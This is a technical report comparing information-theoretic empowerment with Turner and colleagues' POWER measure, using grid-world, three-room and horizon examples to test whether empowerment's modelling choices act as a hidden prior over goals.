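# Modelling choices in empowerment and whether they amount to a prior over goals

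## Empowerment, POWER and the question between them

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will sense later. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in 2005. They built it from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines. It scores a situation in bits, without reference to any task, and a high score means roughly that the agent has many different futures open to it and could tell them apart.

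POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, measures something similar to empowerment in a different way. Alexander Turner and four co-authors defined it as the value that an ideally competent agent could get from a situation, averaged over the goals it might have. Computing it requires first choosing those goals and how much weight each one gets. This assignment of weights is the goal distribution, or prior over goals.

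Empowerment doesn't seem to need a distribution over goals, but it does require choosing how far ahead to look, which actions count and what the agent can sense. These choices may play the same role as the goal distribution in POWER. If so, "task-independent" is a misleading description of empowerment, because it still involves a choice of goals, only a less noticeable one. Otherwise, empowerment captures something about a situation that holds whatever the agent wants.

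### A floor of nine tiles

A robot stands on a floor of nine square tiles, three by three, with a wall around the outside. The *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, which here is the tile the robot stands on. The robot's *actions* are to step north, south, east or west, or to stay put. A *transition* rule links each state and action to the next state. Here the rule is deterministic: a step always moves the robot one tile in the chosen direction, or leaves it in place if the wall is in the way. If outcomes were uncertain, the rule would give the probability of each possible next state. The *sensor* gives the robot some function of the state, which for now is the exact tile.

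POWER needs three notions beyond those empowerment uses. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and so encodes a goal. For example, assigning 1 to the north-east corner and 0 everywhere else encodes the goal "be in the north-east corner". The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. A γ near 0 makes the agent short-sighted, while a γ near 1 makes it weigh the distant future almost as heavily as the next step.

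### Empowerment as a channel capacity

Suppose somebody watches only the robot's sensor and tries to work out what the robot did. Mutual information measures how much the watcher learns, on average. Write A for the action and Y for the later sensor reading. Entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures in bits how uncertain the reading is beforehand, and H(Y | A) measures how uncertain it remains once the action is known. The difference is the mutual information:

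I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Put the robot in the south-west corner and let it choose only between north and east. If it tosses a fair coin, the reading reveals the choice completely, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If it always goes north, the reading tells the watcher nothing new and the figure is 0, although the floor and the robot are the same as before. Mutual information therefore depends on how the sender behaves. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

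C = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

On the sound floor, this two-action channel has a capacity of 1 bit. On a slippery floor that sends the robot the wrong way one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), applied this to a whole sequence of n actions. The sequence is the message, and the sensor reading after the last action is what arrives at the other end. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of that channel:

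Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Y after n steps), starting from s

On this definition, an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same observations has no empowerment. The distribution over actions that attains the maximum is called the *source distribution*. It is used only to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their survey, *Empowerment*, that even an agent that seeks out empowered states does not act according to this distribution.

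In a deterministic world the whole apparatus collapses into counting. Each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty remains, H(Y | A) = 0, and the mutual information is simply H(Y). Now suppose that k different readings are reachable in n steps. The entropy of a variable with k possible values is at most log₂ k, and it reaches that ceiling when all k are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely: pick one action sequence that leads to each reading, ignore the duplicates, and give each chosen sequence probability 1/k. Hence

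Eₙ(s) = log₂ k

where k is the number of distinguishable outcomes in the *reachable set*, the states the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

With two steps the robot has 25 action sequences. From a corner they take it to only 6 different tiles, and from the centre they take it to all 9.

| Starting tile | Readings after 1 step | Empowerment | Readings after 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
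| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |

Cells differ in empowerment here only because of the walls. Klyubin and his co-authors worked out that on an infinite grid with no walls, an agent with these five actions can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps (5 in one step, 13 in two) from any starting cell, so every cell has the same empowerment.

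The count depends only on how many tiles the robot can reach, not on which ones. A tile with a charging point counts the same as a bare one. One could describe this as having no view about goals, or as the view that all distinguishable outcomes matter equally.

### POWER and its goal distribution

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would tend to keep their options open, and for that they needed a number for how useful a state is across goals. They started from the optimal value V*(s), the largest discounted sum of rewards that any policy can collect from state s for a given reward function R. They then averaged over a distribution D of reward functions:

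POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R from D of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

The simplest case is a dead end, a state the agent can never leave. There V* is R(s)/(1 − γ), so the bracket equals γR(s)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front leaves R(s). If D gives each state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2, so a dead end has POWER 1/2. If the agent can instead stay or move to one other state and remain there, it chooses the better of the two, and POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two uniform draws. Turner and his co-authors give both figures. In general, the largest of k such draws averages k/(k + 1).

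That formula gives the POWER of all nine tiles at the two extremes of γ. As γ approaches 0, only the next tile matters, and POWER is 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 in the middle of a side and 5/6 at the centre. This ranks the tiles in the same order as one-step empowerment. As γ approaches 1, the delay in reaching the best tile makes almost no difference, and every tile has POWER close to 9/10. In computer experiments on small grids, Harris found that the centre had higher POWER than the corner on a three-by-three floor like this one.

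All of this holds for independent uniform rewards. If D instead contains a single goal, "be in the south-west corner", with reward 1 there and 0 elsewhere, a robot already in that corner has POWER 1. A robot at the centre needs two steps to get there, and its POWER is γ, say 0.9. The corner now has more POWER than the centre, although the floor hasn't changed. Turner and colleagues note that a suitable distribution can give even a dead end the maximum POWER, so their theorems are about what happens under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

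People who know nothing about an agent's goals commonly use an *exchangeable* distribution, which stays the same when the outcomes swap labels, so no outcome is favoured in advance. Independent uniform rewards have this property. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) calls the same condition "symmetric" and uses it as part of a model of ignorance about an agent's final goals, but concludes that power cannot always rank the agent's options without substantive information about those goals.

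An exchangeable distribution also has to be defined over a particular list of outcomes. Indifference among nine tiles is different from indifference among three columns of tiles, and ignorance of the robot's goals does not determine which list to use.

### Why empowerment's authors call it task-independent

Klyubin and his co-authors were reacting to the nuisance of having to write a new utility function, a score for how good each situation is, whenever an adaptive system's task changed. Homeostasis, by which living things keep temperature or blood sugar within bounds, seemed to offer a more general method, but the variables to keep steady differ between species. The authors hoped for a function that would be the same for all species.

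They thought their examples had a common element, which was that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account each give an agent more things it could do. Players of the board game Othello had found that maximising mobility, the number of moves available, is a good strategy. Bits provide a common unit for all these cases, and the 2005 paper calls the measure universal because it does not depend on the task or on the "meaning" of actions and states. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) makes the same point, deriving the measure solely from the loop that runs from an agent's actions through the world and back to its sensors.

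Researchers who prefer goal-based measures agree that goals are missing from empowerment, and some count this as a fault. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe goals as completely absent from it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain goals, and they build a measure that does. Yet their measure gives log₂ k to a person who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals, the same value that empowerment gives for k reachable readings.

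The empowerment formula contains no reward term, but two people who study the same robot on the same floor may still rank the tiles differently. Salge and colleagues' definition of task-independence exempts "minor niche-dependent parameters", but a parameter that can change which state ranks first is hard to call minor. Elsewhere in the same survey, they say that several choices in applying empowerment can affect the result, and that which state ranks first may depend on the agent's sensors.

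### The five settings

The *horizon*, n, sets what the 2008 paper describes as the measure's foresight, so anything beyond n steps has no effect on the score. On the nine tiles, the centre scores higher than the corner at one step, but at four steps they tie because an agent can reach every tile from either. Turner and colleagues object that n is arbitrary. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces n with a random stopping time governed by a discount factor, which someone still has to choose.

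Empowerment can also be defined as open loop or closed loop. In the original, open-loop definition, the agent commits to all n actions at the start and carries them out regardless of what it observes. In a closed-loop version, each action may depend on what the agent has observed so far. This makes no difference for the robot, because the floor is deterministic and the starting tile is known, so the robot learns nothing along the way. It can matter when outcomes are random. Ji and colleagues use a closed-loop version, as do Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who read the outcome from the whole path instead of its endpoint.

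The analyst has to choose which *actions* to include. Removing "stay put" reduces the number of one-step outcomes from 5 to 4 in the centre but leaves it at 3 in the corner, because a robot in a corner can still stay where it is by walking into the wall. If actions vary continuously, as the force of a motor does, the analyst usually has to limit their size as well, or the capacity can become infinite.

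The *sensor* determines what counts as an outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv raised this difficulty in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from 2005, with the example of turning a page. Using the left hand or the right has the same outcome if an observer looks only at which page is showing afterwards, but different outcomes if the observer includes the feel of the moving hand. They settled this by appealing to what the agent itself perceives, but they also allowed a later analyst to replace the final reading with any function of what happens after the actions begin. More recent work sometimes describes the sensor in terms that are hard to distinguish from goals. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), an agent "need not care about its entire future state", and the sensor picks out the parts that the agent seeks to control.

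Finally, *coarse-graining* merges several states or readings into one, so the differences among them no longer count. Any sensor with limited resolution does this, and so does any analyst who rounds a continuous position to the nearest tile. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses both ways of talking about empowerment. It describes empowerment as a generic, task-agnostic utility, and shortly afterwards defines it relative to a given horizon and a "resolution convention".

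POWER also needs several of these settings. It has an action set, a discount factor and a list of states, and it is closed loop because it works with policies. Unlike empowerment, it also has a goal distribution. Empowerment has a sensor, which POWER lacks, so the sensor is the most obvious candidate for a prior over goals, though not the only one.

### Three claims to keep apart

"The settings amount to a prior over goals" can mean several things, and a small example helps to separate them. With a sensor that reads the robot's exact tile, the middle tile on the north side of the floor and the middle tile on the west side each have 4 one-step outcomes, so their empowerment is equal. If the sensor reads only the east–west position, the robot can produce three readings in one step from the north tile but only two from the west tile, so the north tile has higher empowerment, 1.58 bits against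 1. If the sensor reads only the north–south position, the west tile has higher empowerment by the same margin. This is a *reversal*, a change in the order of two situations caused by a change in a setting while the world stays the same.

The *ranking claim* is that, for a given setting, some goal distribution makes POWER rank the situations in the same order as empowerment does. It holds here, because if the rewards depend only on the east–west position, with an independent uniform draw for each of the three columns, a short-sighted agent has POWER 3/4 on the north side and 2/3 on the west side. This is weak evidence on its own, since a distribution over reward functions has many free parameters, and someone who can adjust them after seeing the empowerment ranking will often find a fit.

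The *substitution claim* is stronger: changing the setting has the same effect as changing the goal distribution while the floor, the actions and the discount factor stay fixed. This requires a single rule that assigns a goal distribution to every value of the setting. The two sensors meet this requirement on this pair of tiles, because switching the rewards from columns to rows reverses the tiles' ranking by POWER, just as switching sensors reversed their ranking by empowerment. A longer horizon is less likely to meet it, since POWER already has a discount factor to represent how far the agent looks ahead.

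The *description claim*, by contrast, is that the setting only records what the agent is like and carries no information about goals. If the robot's only sensor gives its east–west position, then by the reasoning of the 2005 work that sensor is part of the robot's body, and nobody chose it to favour anything.

The description claim and the ranking claim can both be true, since a sensor may be a plain fact about a machine and still produce the same order as a particular set of goals. The description claim fits less easily with the substitution claim, because a setting can come from the body and yet affect every comparison made with it as a goal distribution would. In that case, "says nothing about goals" correctly describes where the setting came from but not its effect on the ranking.

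The disagreement may have practical consequences. Ji and colleagues proved that, in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees an agent some ability to adapt to a reward function it did not know beforehand, provided that the reward comes from an isotropic distribution, which favours no direction in the space of rewards. When the distribution is lopsided, the guarantee fails, and an agent in a highly empowered state may be unable to adapt at all.

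## What goal distribution empowerment corresponds to

In deterministic worlds, a uniform goal distribution over the possible sensor readings ranks states exactly as empowerment does, and this distribution can be specified in advance. When outcomes are uncertain, no goal distribution gives the same ranking as empowerment.

### When actions have certain results

Take a deterministic world with N possible sensor readings, and suppose that a goal pays out once, according to the reading after step n. A goal is then a list of N rewards, R₁ to R_N. From a state with k reachable readings, the agent can collect whichever of those k rewards is largest, because some action sequence leads to each of them. The state's average value across goals is therefore

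V(s) = average of the largest Rᵢ among the readings i reachable from s

Relabelling the readings doesn't change an exchangeable goal distribution, so V depends only on the number of readings the agent can reach, k, and can be written M_k. One more reachable reading can't lower the maximum, so M_k never falls as k grows. Empowerment is log₂ k, which rises with k, so the two measures never rank a pair of states in opposite orders.

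Two familiar distributions show how this works. If the goal is to produce one particular reading and every reading is equally likely to be the target, the agent's attainment (the probability that it reaches its goal) is k/N. If the rewards are instead independent and uniform, the best of k averages k/(k + 1), as in the POWER calculation. With two steps on the nine-tile floor, the figures are:

| Starting tile | Readings | Empowerment | Attainment of a random target | Average best uniform reward |
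|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.667 | 0.857 |
| Middle of a side | 7 | 2.81 bits | 0.778 | 0.875 |
| Centre | 9 | 3.17 bits | 1.000 | 0.900 |

This is better evidence for the ranking claim than a fit found after the fact, because the same distribution works for every state and every deterministic world with those readings, and we can choose it without looking at the empowerment scores. Including readings that no state can reach doesn't change the order, since they lower every attainment figure by the same factor.

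But exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee that an extra reading adds value. Suppose the goal is to end up anywhere except on one randomly chosen tile. An agent that can reach only one tile succeeds eight times in nine, and an agent that can reach two or more always succeeds. All nine starting tiles can reach at least two, so they have the same value even though their empowerment differs. For M_k to keep rising, each additional reading must sometimes bring a higher reward than all the others. Empowerment therefore fits goals of reaching a particular state better than goals of avoiding one.

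Turner and colleagues prove theorems about most ways of shuffling rewards. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, shuffling leaves their distribution unchanged, so the theorems become ordinary inequalities. However, POWER includes reward from every step, so it matches empowerment exactly only when only the next step counts.

One goal distribution reproduces states' empowerment values as well as their ranking. It draws each reward independently from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model extremes such as the highest flood of the year. With the right scale, the largest of k such rewards averages log₂ k plus a constant that is the same for every state.

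The exact values matter when an agent's choices have uncertain outcomes. Suppose it can move to a state with 4 reachable readings, or toss a coin that sends it either to a state with 1 or to a state with 9. The sure move gives 2 bits of empowerment, and the coin toss gives 1.58 on average. If the goal is instead to reach one of nine readings, chosen at random, the agent can reach it with probability 4/9 after the sure move and 5/9 with the coin toss. Empowerment and single-target goals therefore favor different choices, even though they rank every pair of these states the same way.

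Even the agreement on pairs can fail when the weights are unequal, and not all the weight has to be on the south-west corner. In one step, a robot in that corner can reach 3 tiles and a robot at the centre can reach 5, but the centre robot can't reach the corner. If the corner has weight w as the target and the other eight tiles share the rest equally, attainment is w + 2(1 − w)/8 from the corner and 5(1 − w)/8 from the centre. Attainment is higher from the corner once w exceeds 3/11, or about 27 per cent, compared with a weight of 11 per cent if all tiles were weighted equally. In deterministic worlds, then, empowerment ranks states as an agent with evenly spread goals would, and somebody whose goals are uneven enough should rank them differently.

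### Three rooms that no goal distribution can rank

No choice of goals can extend the match to noisy worlds, which matters because real actions often fail. The proof that follows is original to this report and needs only a little arithmetic.

Imagine three rooms, each with a light that turns green or red once. The agent sets a dial that controls the probability of green. In the Low room the dial runs from 0 to 1/2, in the High room from 1/2 to 1, and in the Middle room from 1/4 to 3/4. The light's color is the only outcome.

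The empowerment of the Low room depends only on the two ends of the dial, since any setting in between just mixes them. Ji and colleagues used this channel to show that choosing both inputs equally often is not always best. The best source chooses the 1/2 end two times in five and the 0 end three times in five. Green then appears one time in five, so the entropy of the light is 0.722 bits. Once the setting is known, one bit of uncertainty remains at the 1/2 end and none at the 0 end, which averages 2/5 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The empowerment is therefore 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. The High room is the mirror image and has the same empowerment. In the Middle room, the best source uses both ends equally, and the empowerment is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits.

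A goal for the agent can be any pair of rewards for green and red. The agent's expected reward changes linearly as it turns the dial, so one end of the dial is always best.

| Room | Chance of green if green pays more | Chance of green if red pays more | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/2 | 0 | 0.322 bits |
| High | 1 | 1/2 | 0.322 bits |
| Middle | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.189 bits |

Whichever colour has the higher reward, the chance of green in the Middle room is exactly halfway between the chances in the other two rooms, so the expected reward is halfway between as well. Since this is true for each goal, it is also true for the average over any distribution of goals. No distribution of goals can therefore rank the Middle room below both of the others, as empowerment does.

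Rescaling an average goal value can't make it agree with empowerment on these three rooms, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change their order. Under an exchangeable distribution, all three rooms tie because each dial covers a range of probabilities of the same width, one half.

The two rooms have different capacities because capacity depends on how well an observer can infer the dial setting from the light. A green light in the Low room proves that the dial was at the 1/2 end, while neither colour in the Middle room proves where the dial was. An agent that only wants one colour or the other gains nothing from such proof.

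The argument relies on scoring a goal by its expected reward, as POWER does, so it does not apply to Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that this measure raises the probability of attaining each goal to a power greater than 1 before adding the results, to favour reliable success. With squares, the Low and High rooms each score 1² + (1/2)² = 1.25, and the Middle room scores 2 × (3/4)² = 1.125, so the Middle room comes last, as it does under empowerment. A goal-based measure can therefore share empowerment's preference for near-certainty, but only by valuing certainty separately from the goals.

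### A different set of goals at each state

The problem comes from the source distribution, which empowerment optimises separately at each state, whereas POWER uses the same goal distribution everywhere. The resulting maximum can be written as an average over goals, provided the goals may change from state to state.

Write z for the action or skill that the agent uses, where a *skill* is a complete way of behaving, p(y | z) for the probability that it leads to reading y, and q(y) for the overall probability of y under the source distribution p(z). Mutual information is then

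I = Σ p(z) Σ p(y | z) log₂ [p(y | z) / q(y)]

with the outer sum over z and the inner sum over y. Read the logarithm as a reward, r_z(y). It is positive for readings that z makes more likely than usual and negative for those that z makes less likely. The formula now looks like an average over goals: the agent receives goal r_z with probability p(z), responds with z and collects the expected reward.

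At capacity, z is also the best response to r_z, which it must be for this to be the kind of average that POWER uses. An agent that answers r_z with some other action a earns D(a‖q) − D(a‖z), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment is a radius measured by this divergence. At the optimum, no achievable distribution over outcomes is further than the capacity C from the centre q, and every skill that the source uses is at exactly that distance. So a earns at most C, while z earns exactly C because D(z‖z) = 0.

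Each state's empowerment is therefore the average value an ideal agent would get from a goal distribution made for that state. In the Middle room, the two goals are equally likely, and each assigns 0.58 to its preferred colour and −1 to the other. In the Low room, one goal has a probability of two in five and assigns 1.32 to green and −0.68 to red. The other assigns 0.32 to red and an unlimited penalty to green. Anyone comparing the rooms for one agent, or for one population of agents, would use the same goals in every room.

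Reweighting is only part of the difference. If the agent picks each end of the dial with probability 1/2 in every room, the Middle room still comes last, with mutual information of 0.189 bits compared with 0.311 in the Low and High rooms. The overall chance of green, q, still varies between rooms, so the rewards do too.

In a deterministic world, the same construction yields a goal for each of the k reachable readings and none for the rest. The agent always attains its goal and receives a reward of log₂ k. With a fixed random target among N readings, the reward doesn't depend on k, and the agent succeeds k/N of the time. Both rank states in the same order, but the first does so through the size of the reward and the second through the probability of success, which helps to explain why they stop agreeing as soon as success is uncertain.

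The implied goals may also leave out many goals an agent could have. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied algorithms that learn a repertoire of skills by maximising mutual information, before any reward is available. They proved that every skill in the repertoire is optimal for some reward function. But barring coincidences, the repertoire contains at most as many distinct skills as there are states, while the number of policies that could be optimal for some reward can grow exponentially. In one of their three-state examples, the algorithm learns only two skills and assigns every other skill a probability of zero.

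Their main theorem offers another way to connect capacity with goals, and it involves no average at all. Think of it as a game. The agent first chooses a distribution over states, ρ, as its starting point for learning. An opponent then chooses any reward function r. The agent adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*, and pays both for any reward it still misses (its *regret*) and for the distance it has moved:

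min over ρ, max over r, min over ρ* of [regret of ρ* under r + D(ρ*‖ρ)] = max over p(z) of I(Z; S)

The right-hand side is the capacity of the channel from skills to states. The opponent can make the rewards as large as it likes, so even slightly suboptimal behaviour can produce arbitrarily large regret. The agent must therefore move all the way to the optimal behaviour, and the opponent does best to make that the behaviour furthest from ρ, the agent's starting point. The agent's best choice of ρ is then the centre of the possible behaviours.

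On this view, capacity measures how hard it is to prepare for the worst possible goal. The source distribution is the opponent's best mixed strategy, the random choice of skills that is hardest for the agent to prepare for. This worst case isn't a prior over goals in the usual sense, because it doesn't represent a belief about what the agent will want. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same contrast with meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly and typically judges it by average performance over a distribution of tasks.

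The result assumes an idealised learner that can move directly from one distribution over states to another, with no account of how it gathers data or updates its policy. The paper calls this model of learning somewhat unrealistic. The result is also difficult to use for ranking states, because a higher capacity means a higher worst-case cost of adaptation. A state that allows a wider range of behaviours also lets the opponent demand more distant ones. The theorem identifies the best starting point within one set of possible behaviours, but it doesn't show that a larger set is better.

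### Two reliable options or three unreliable ones

The rooms were built to make an impossibility proof as simple as possible. Ji and colleagues give an example closer to an ordinary choice, in which an agent must choose between two reliable options and three unreliable ones. In world X, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In world Y, it can aim at any of three targets. It hits the one it aims at with probability 23/30 and each of the others with probability 7/60, so its empowerment is 0.568 bits.

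Comparing X and Y under a single goal distribution requires a shared list of outcomes. Suppose there are three, the third of which is out of reach in X. The probability of reaching a randomly chosen target is 2/3 (0.667) in X and 23/30 (0.767) in Y, so Y is better, contrary to the empowerment ranking. With independent uniform rewards, X is worth 0.667 and Y is worth 0.6625, so X is slightly better. Both goal distributions are exchangeable, so treating all outcomes alike no longer settles the order, as it did in a deterministic world.

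It's easy to see what decides the matter by describing Y differently. Aiming in Y is equivalent to getting the chosen target 65 per cent of the time and a target at random, possibly the same one, the other 35 per cent. Let μ be the average reward of one outcome, M₂ the average of the best of two and M₃ the average of the best of three. Then

value of X = M₂

value of Y = 0.35 μ + 0.65 M₃

Y wins if the best of three outcomes exceeds the average by more than 1.54 times the margin of the best of two. This ratio of margins is higher when good outcomes are rarer. With a single target, the ratio is 2, because a third option is as likely to contain the target as either of the others, and Y wins. With independent rewards from any symmetric distribution, the ratio is exactly 1.5, and X wins narrowly. If the goal is to avoid one outcome, the ratio is 1 and X wins easily, because at least one of two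 sure options already avoids it.

| Score | X | Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 1.000 | 0.568 | X |
| Reach one random target | 0.667 | 0.767 | Y |
| Avoid one random outcome | 1.000 | 0.883 | X |
| Independent uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.6625 | X |
| Gaussian rewards, same variance in both worlds | 0.977 | 0.953 | X |
| Gaussian rewards, variance set separately for each world | 0.798 | 0.953 | Y |
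| Gumbel rewards, bits above the average reward | 1.000 | 1.030 | Y |

The rewards in the Gumbel row reproduce empowerment exactly, up to a constant, in every deterministic world, yet they rank X and Y in the opposite order from empowerment. Matching empowerment where actions are reliable therefore doesn't guarantee a match where they aren't.

Ji and colleagues report that Y is better for adapting to Gaussian rewards, and they take this as evidence that information and reward can rank states differently. Their conclusion is correct, as single-target goals show, but the Gaussian comparison depends on how they set the variance. They make it equal to the number of targets in each world, so that splitting a state into several finer ones leaves the returns unchanged. The variance is therefore 2 in X and 3 in Y, which gives the agent in Y more variable rewards as well as more targets to choose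 from.

A shared list of three outcomes requires a variance of 3 in both worlds, which raises the value of X from 0.798 to 0.977 and reverses the order. The paper doesn't include this calculation, which shows how easily a goal distribution can change without anyone intending it.

### Guarantees that assume a distribution of rewards

Some researchers have tried to prove that an empowered agent will do well when it eventually receives a goal. Those proofs need a distribution over goals.

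Ji and colleagues consider an agent that has learned a set of skills, then sees a reward function and picks the skill that suits it best. Let J(s) be the expected reward of that best skill, averaged over Gaussian reward functions with a mean of zero. They proved that

J(s) ≥ I(Z; S₊) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where S₊ is a future state and I is in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. Since c√(2π) is close to 2, the guaranteed reward is roughly half the information.

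The proof has two steps. The first uses the fact that the best skill must do at least as well as any given skill and at least as well as the average of all skills. The expected reward from being able to choose between the given skill and the average is proportional to the distance between them, which is greater when the skills lead to more distinct futures. The second step shows that mutual information can be large only if the skills are, on average, far from their common mean. High mutual information therefore implies that there is something to gain from choosing among skills.

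The theorem allows states to have unequal weights. Each state has a weight b, and the variance of its reward is 1/b, so states with less weight have more variable rewards. The bound is the same for any positive weights. The paper focuses on equal weights, which make the distribution exchangeable.

However, a higher guaranteed minimum doesn't imply a higher actual value. With the paper's own variances, the guarantee is about 0.34 for X and 0.20 for Y, while the actual figures are 0.80 and 0.95. In the paper's experiments, the bound tightened as actions became more reliable and loosened as the number of targets rose. The same limitation applies to the chain of inequalities that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derived between attainment and capacity, which also required them to specify a prior over goals.

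A lopsided distribution weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on the direction in which rewards vary least. A *direction* is a pattern of rewards across states, such as "high in the north, low in the south". Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the rewards after scaling by b, which records how strongly they vary in each direction. Ji and colleagues proved that the lower bound is then multiplied by √λ_min(Σ), where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest variance in any direction. The bound is therefore zero if there is a direction in which rewards don't vary at all.

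A bound of zero might only mean that the proof technique is too weak, so they also constructed a case in which the benefit is zero. From a starting state, an agent can move to any of K targets and must stay there. Its skills carry γ log K of information, which grows without limit as K increases. The total variance of the rewards stays fixed, but all of it lies in directions that the agent's choice can't affect. One such direction raises or lowers the reward at every target by the same amount. Similarly, a traveller might be free to choose any of a thousand hotels in one city but care only about the weather there. The choice conveys about ten bits if γ is near 1, but J is exactly zero.

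This example has no noise, so with K targets empowerment correctly counts K outcomes, and each would be worth having under an exchangeable distribution with independent rewards. The failure comes entirely from a mismatch between the outcomes the agent controls and those that matter to its goals.

A similar assumption appears in work on machines that help people. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to increase a person's influence over future states, so that the assistant wouldn't have to guess what the person wanted. To justify this, they proved an inequality between empowerment and the person's average reward:

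√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Here E is a discounted sum of the mutual information between the person's actions and future states, J is the average reward, and β measures how strongly the person favours better actions. The inequality applies when the discount factor is close enough to 1. E depends on how the person actually behaves, so it isn't a channel capacity, though it is also called empowerment in the paper.

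The proof relies on the fact that, over a long enough horizon, the person's actions and the distant future are connected only through the goal that shaped them both. An observer therefore can't learn more from the actions about that future than about the goal. And the observer can learn much about the goal only if the person has something to gain by choosing actions carefully, which puts a minimum on the reward.

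The theorem assumes that every state is reachable and that rewards are distributed uniformly over a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a fixed total among the states. The rewards are then distributed like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random points, with one piece for each state. This distribution is exchangeable, meaning that it treats all states alike. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions, but would need a correction term to favour the states that people are more likely to want. An assistant that maximises empowerment without this correction therefore relies on the uniform distribution, even though it never represents a goal.

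Broken-stick rewards come close to empowerment in a deterministic world. If a stick is broken into N pieces, the largest of any k of them has an average length of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/N, and the sum in brackets grows almost exactly like the logarithm of k. For X and Y, though, the average values are 0.500 and 0.514, so a person whose goals fit the theorem's assumption would be slightly better off in Y, even though Y has little more than half the empowerment of X.

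## The horizon: when the outcome is read

In an example deterministic world, an agent can start in state A or state B. From A, it can move to any of four rooms in one step, and it then stays in that room for good. From B, it chooses between two new rooms at each of three steps, so it can reach two rooms at the first step, four at the second and eight at the third. It stays in the room it reaches at the third step. The sensor gives the exact room.

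| Step | Rooms from A | Rooms from B | Empowerment of A | Empowerment of B | Average best reward from A | Average best reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.800 | 0.889 |

With a horizon of one step A has more empowerment, at two steps they tie, and from three steps on B has more.

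The last two columns give the matching change of goals. Each room has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent collects only the reward of the room it occupies at the stated step. It should prefer A if it collects at step 1 and B if it collects at step 3. The reward distribution is the same throughout, and only the collection step changes.

At least in deterministic worlds, a horizon of n steps corresponds to goals rewarded at step n, and this gives the single rule that the substitution claim requires. But POWER's reward functions don't depend on time, so the agent collects a state's reward whenever it is in that state. One way to make rewards depend on time is to include a clock in the state, so that "the east room at step 3" and "the east room at step 5" become different states with different rewards. Without a clock, only the discount factor represents timing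 in POWER, so whether the horizon counts as part of a prior over goals depends on whether an agent's patience counts as part of its goal.

Some pairs of states never swap rank as the horizon changes. If an agent can do from one state everything it could do from another, step for step, the first state's empowerment is at least as high at every horizon.

### Very long horizons

One might hope to avoid the choice by making n very large. What happens then depends on the layout of the world.

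Suppose the world is finite, *strongly connected* (the agent can get from any state to any other) and *aperiodic* (the lengths of its round trips have no common factor greater than 1). A strongly connected world is aperiodic if the agent can stand still in at least one state. After some number of steps, the agent can be in any state, wherever it started, and all the scores are equal. On the nine-tile floor this happens at four steps, when every tile has 3.17 bits.

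Salge and colleagues point out that 100-step empowerment would be equally uninformative in their maze. They call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another, so a useful ranking requires limits on what the agent can do or sense. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) maps empowerment on a larger grid at horizons of 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps, and the 32-step map is almost uniform.

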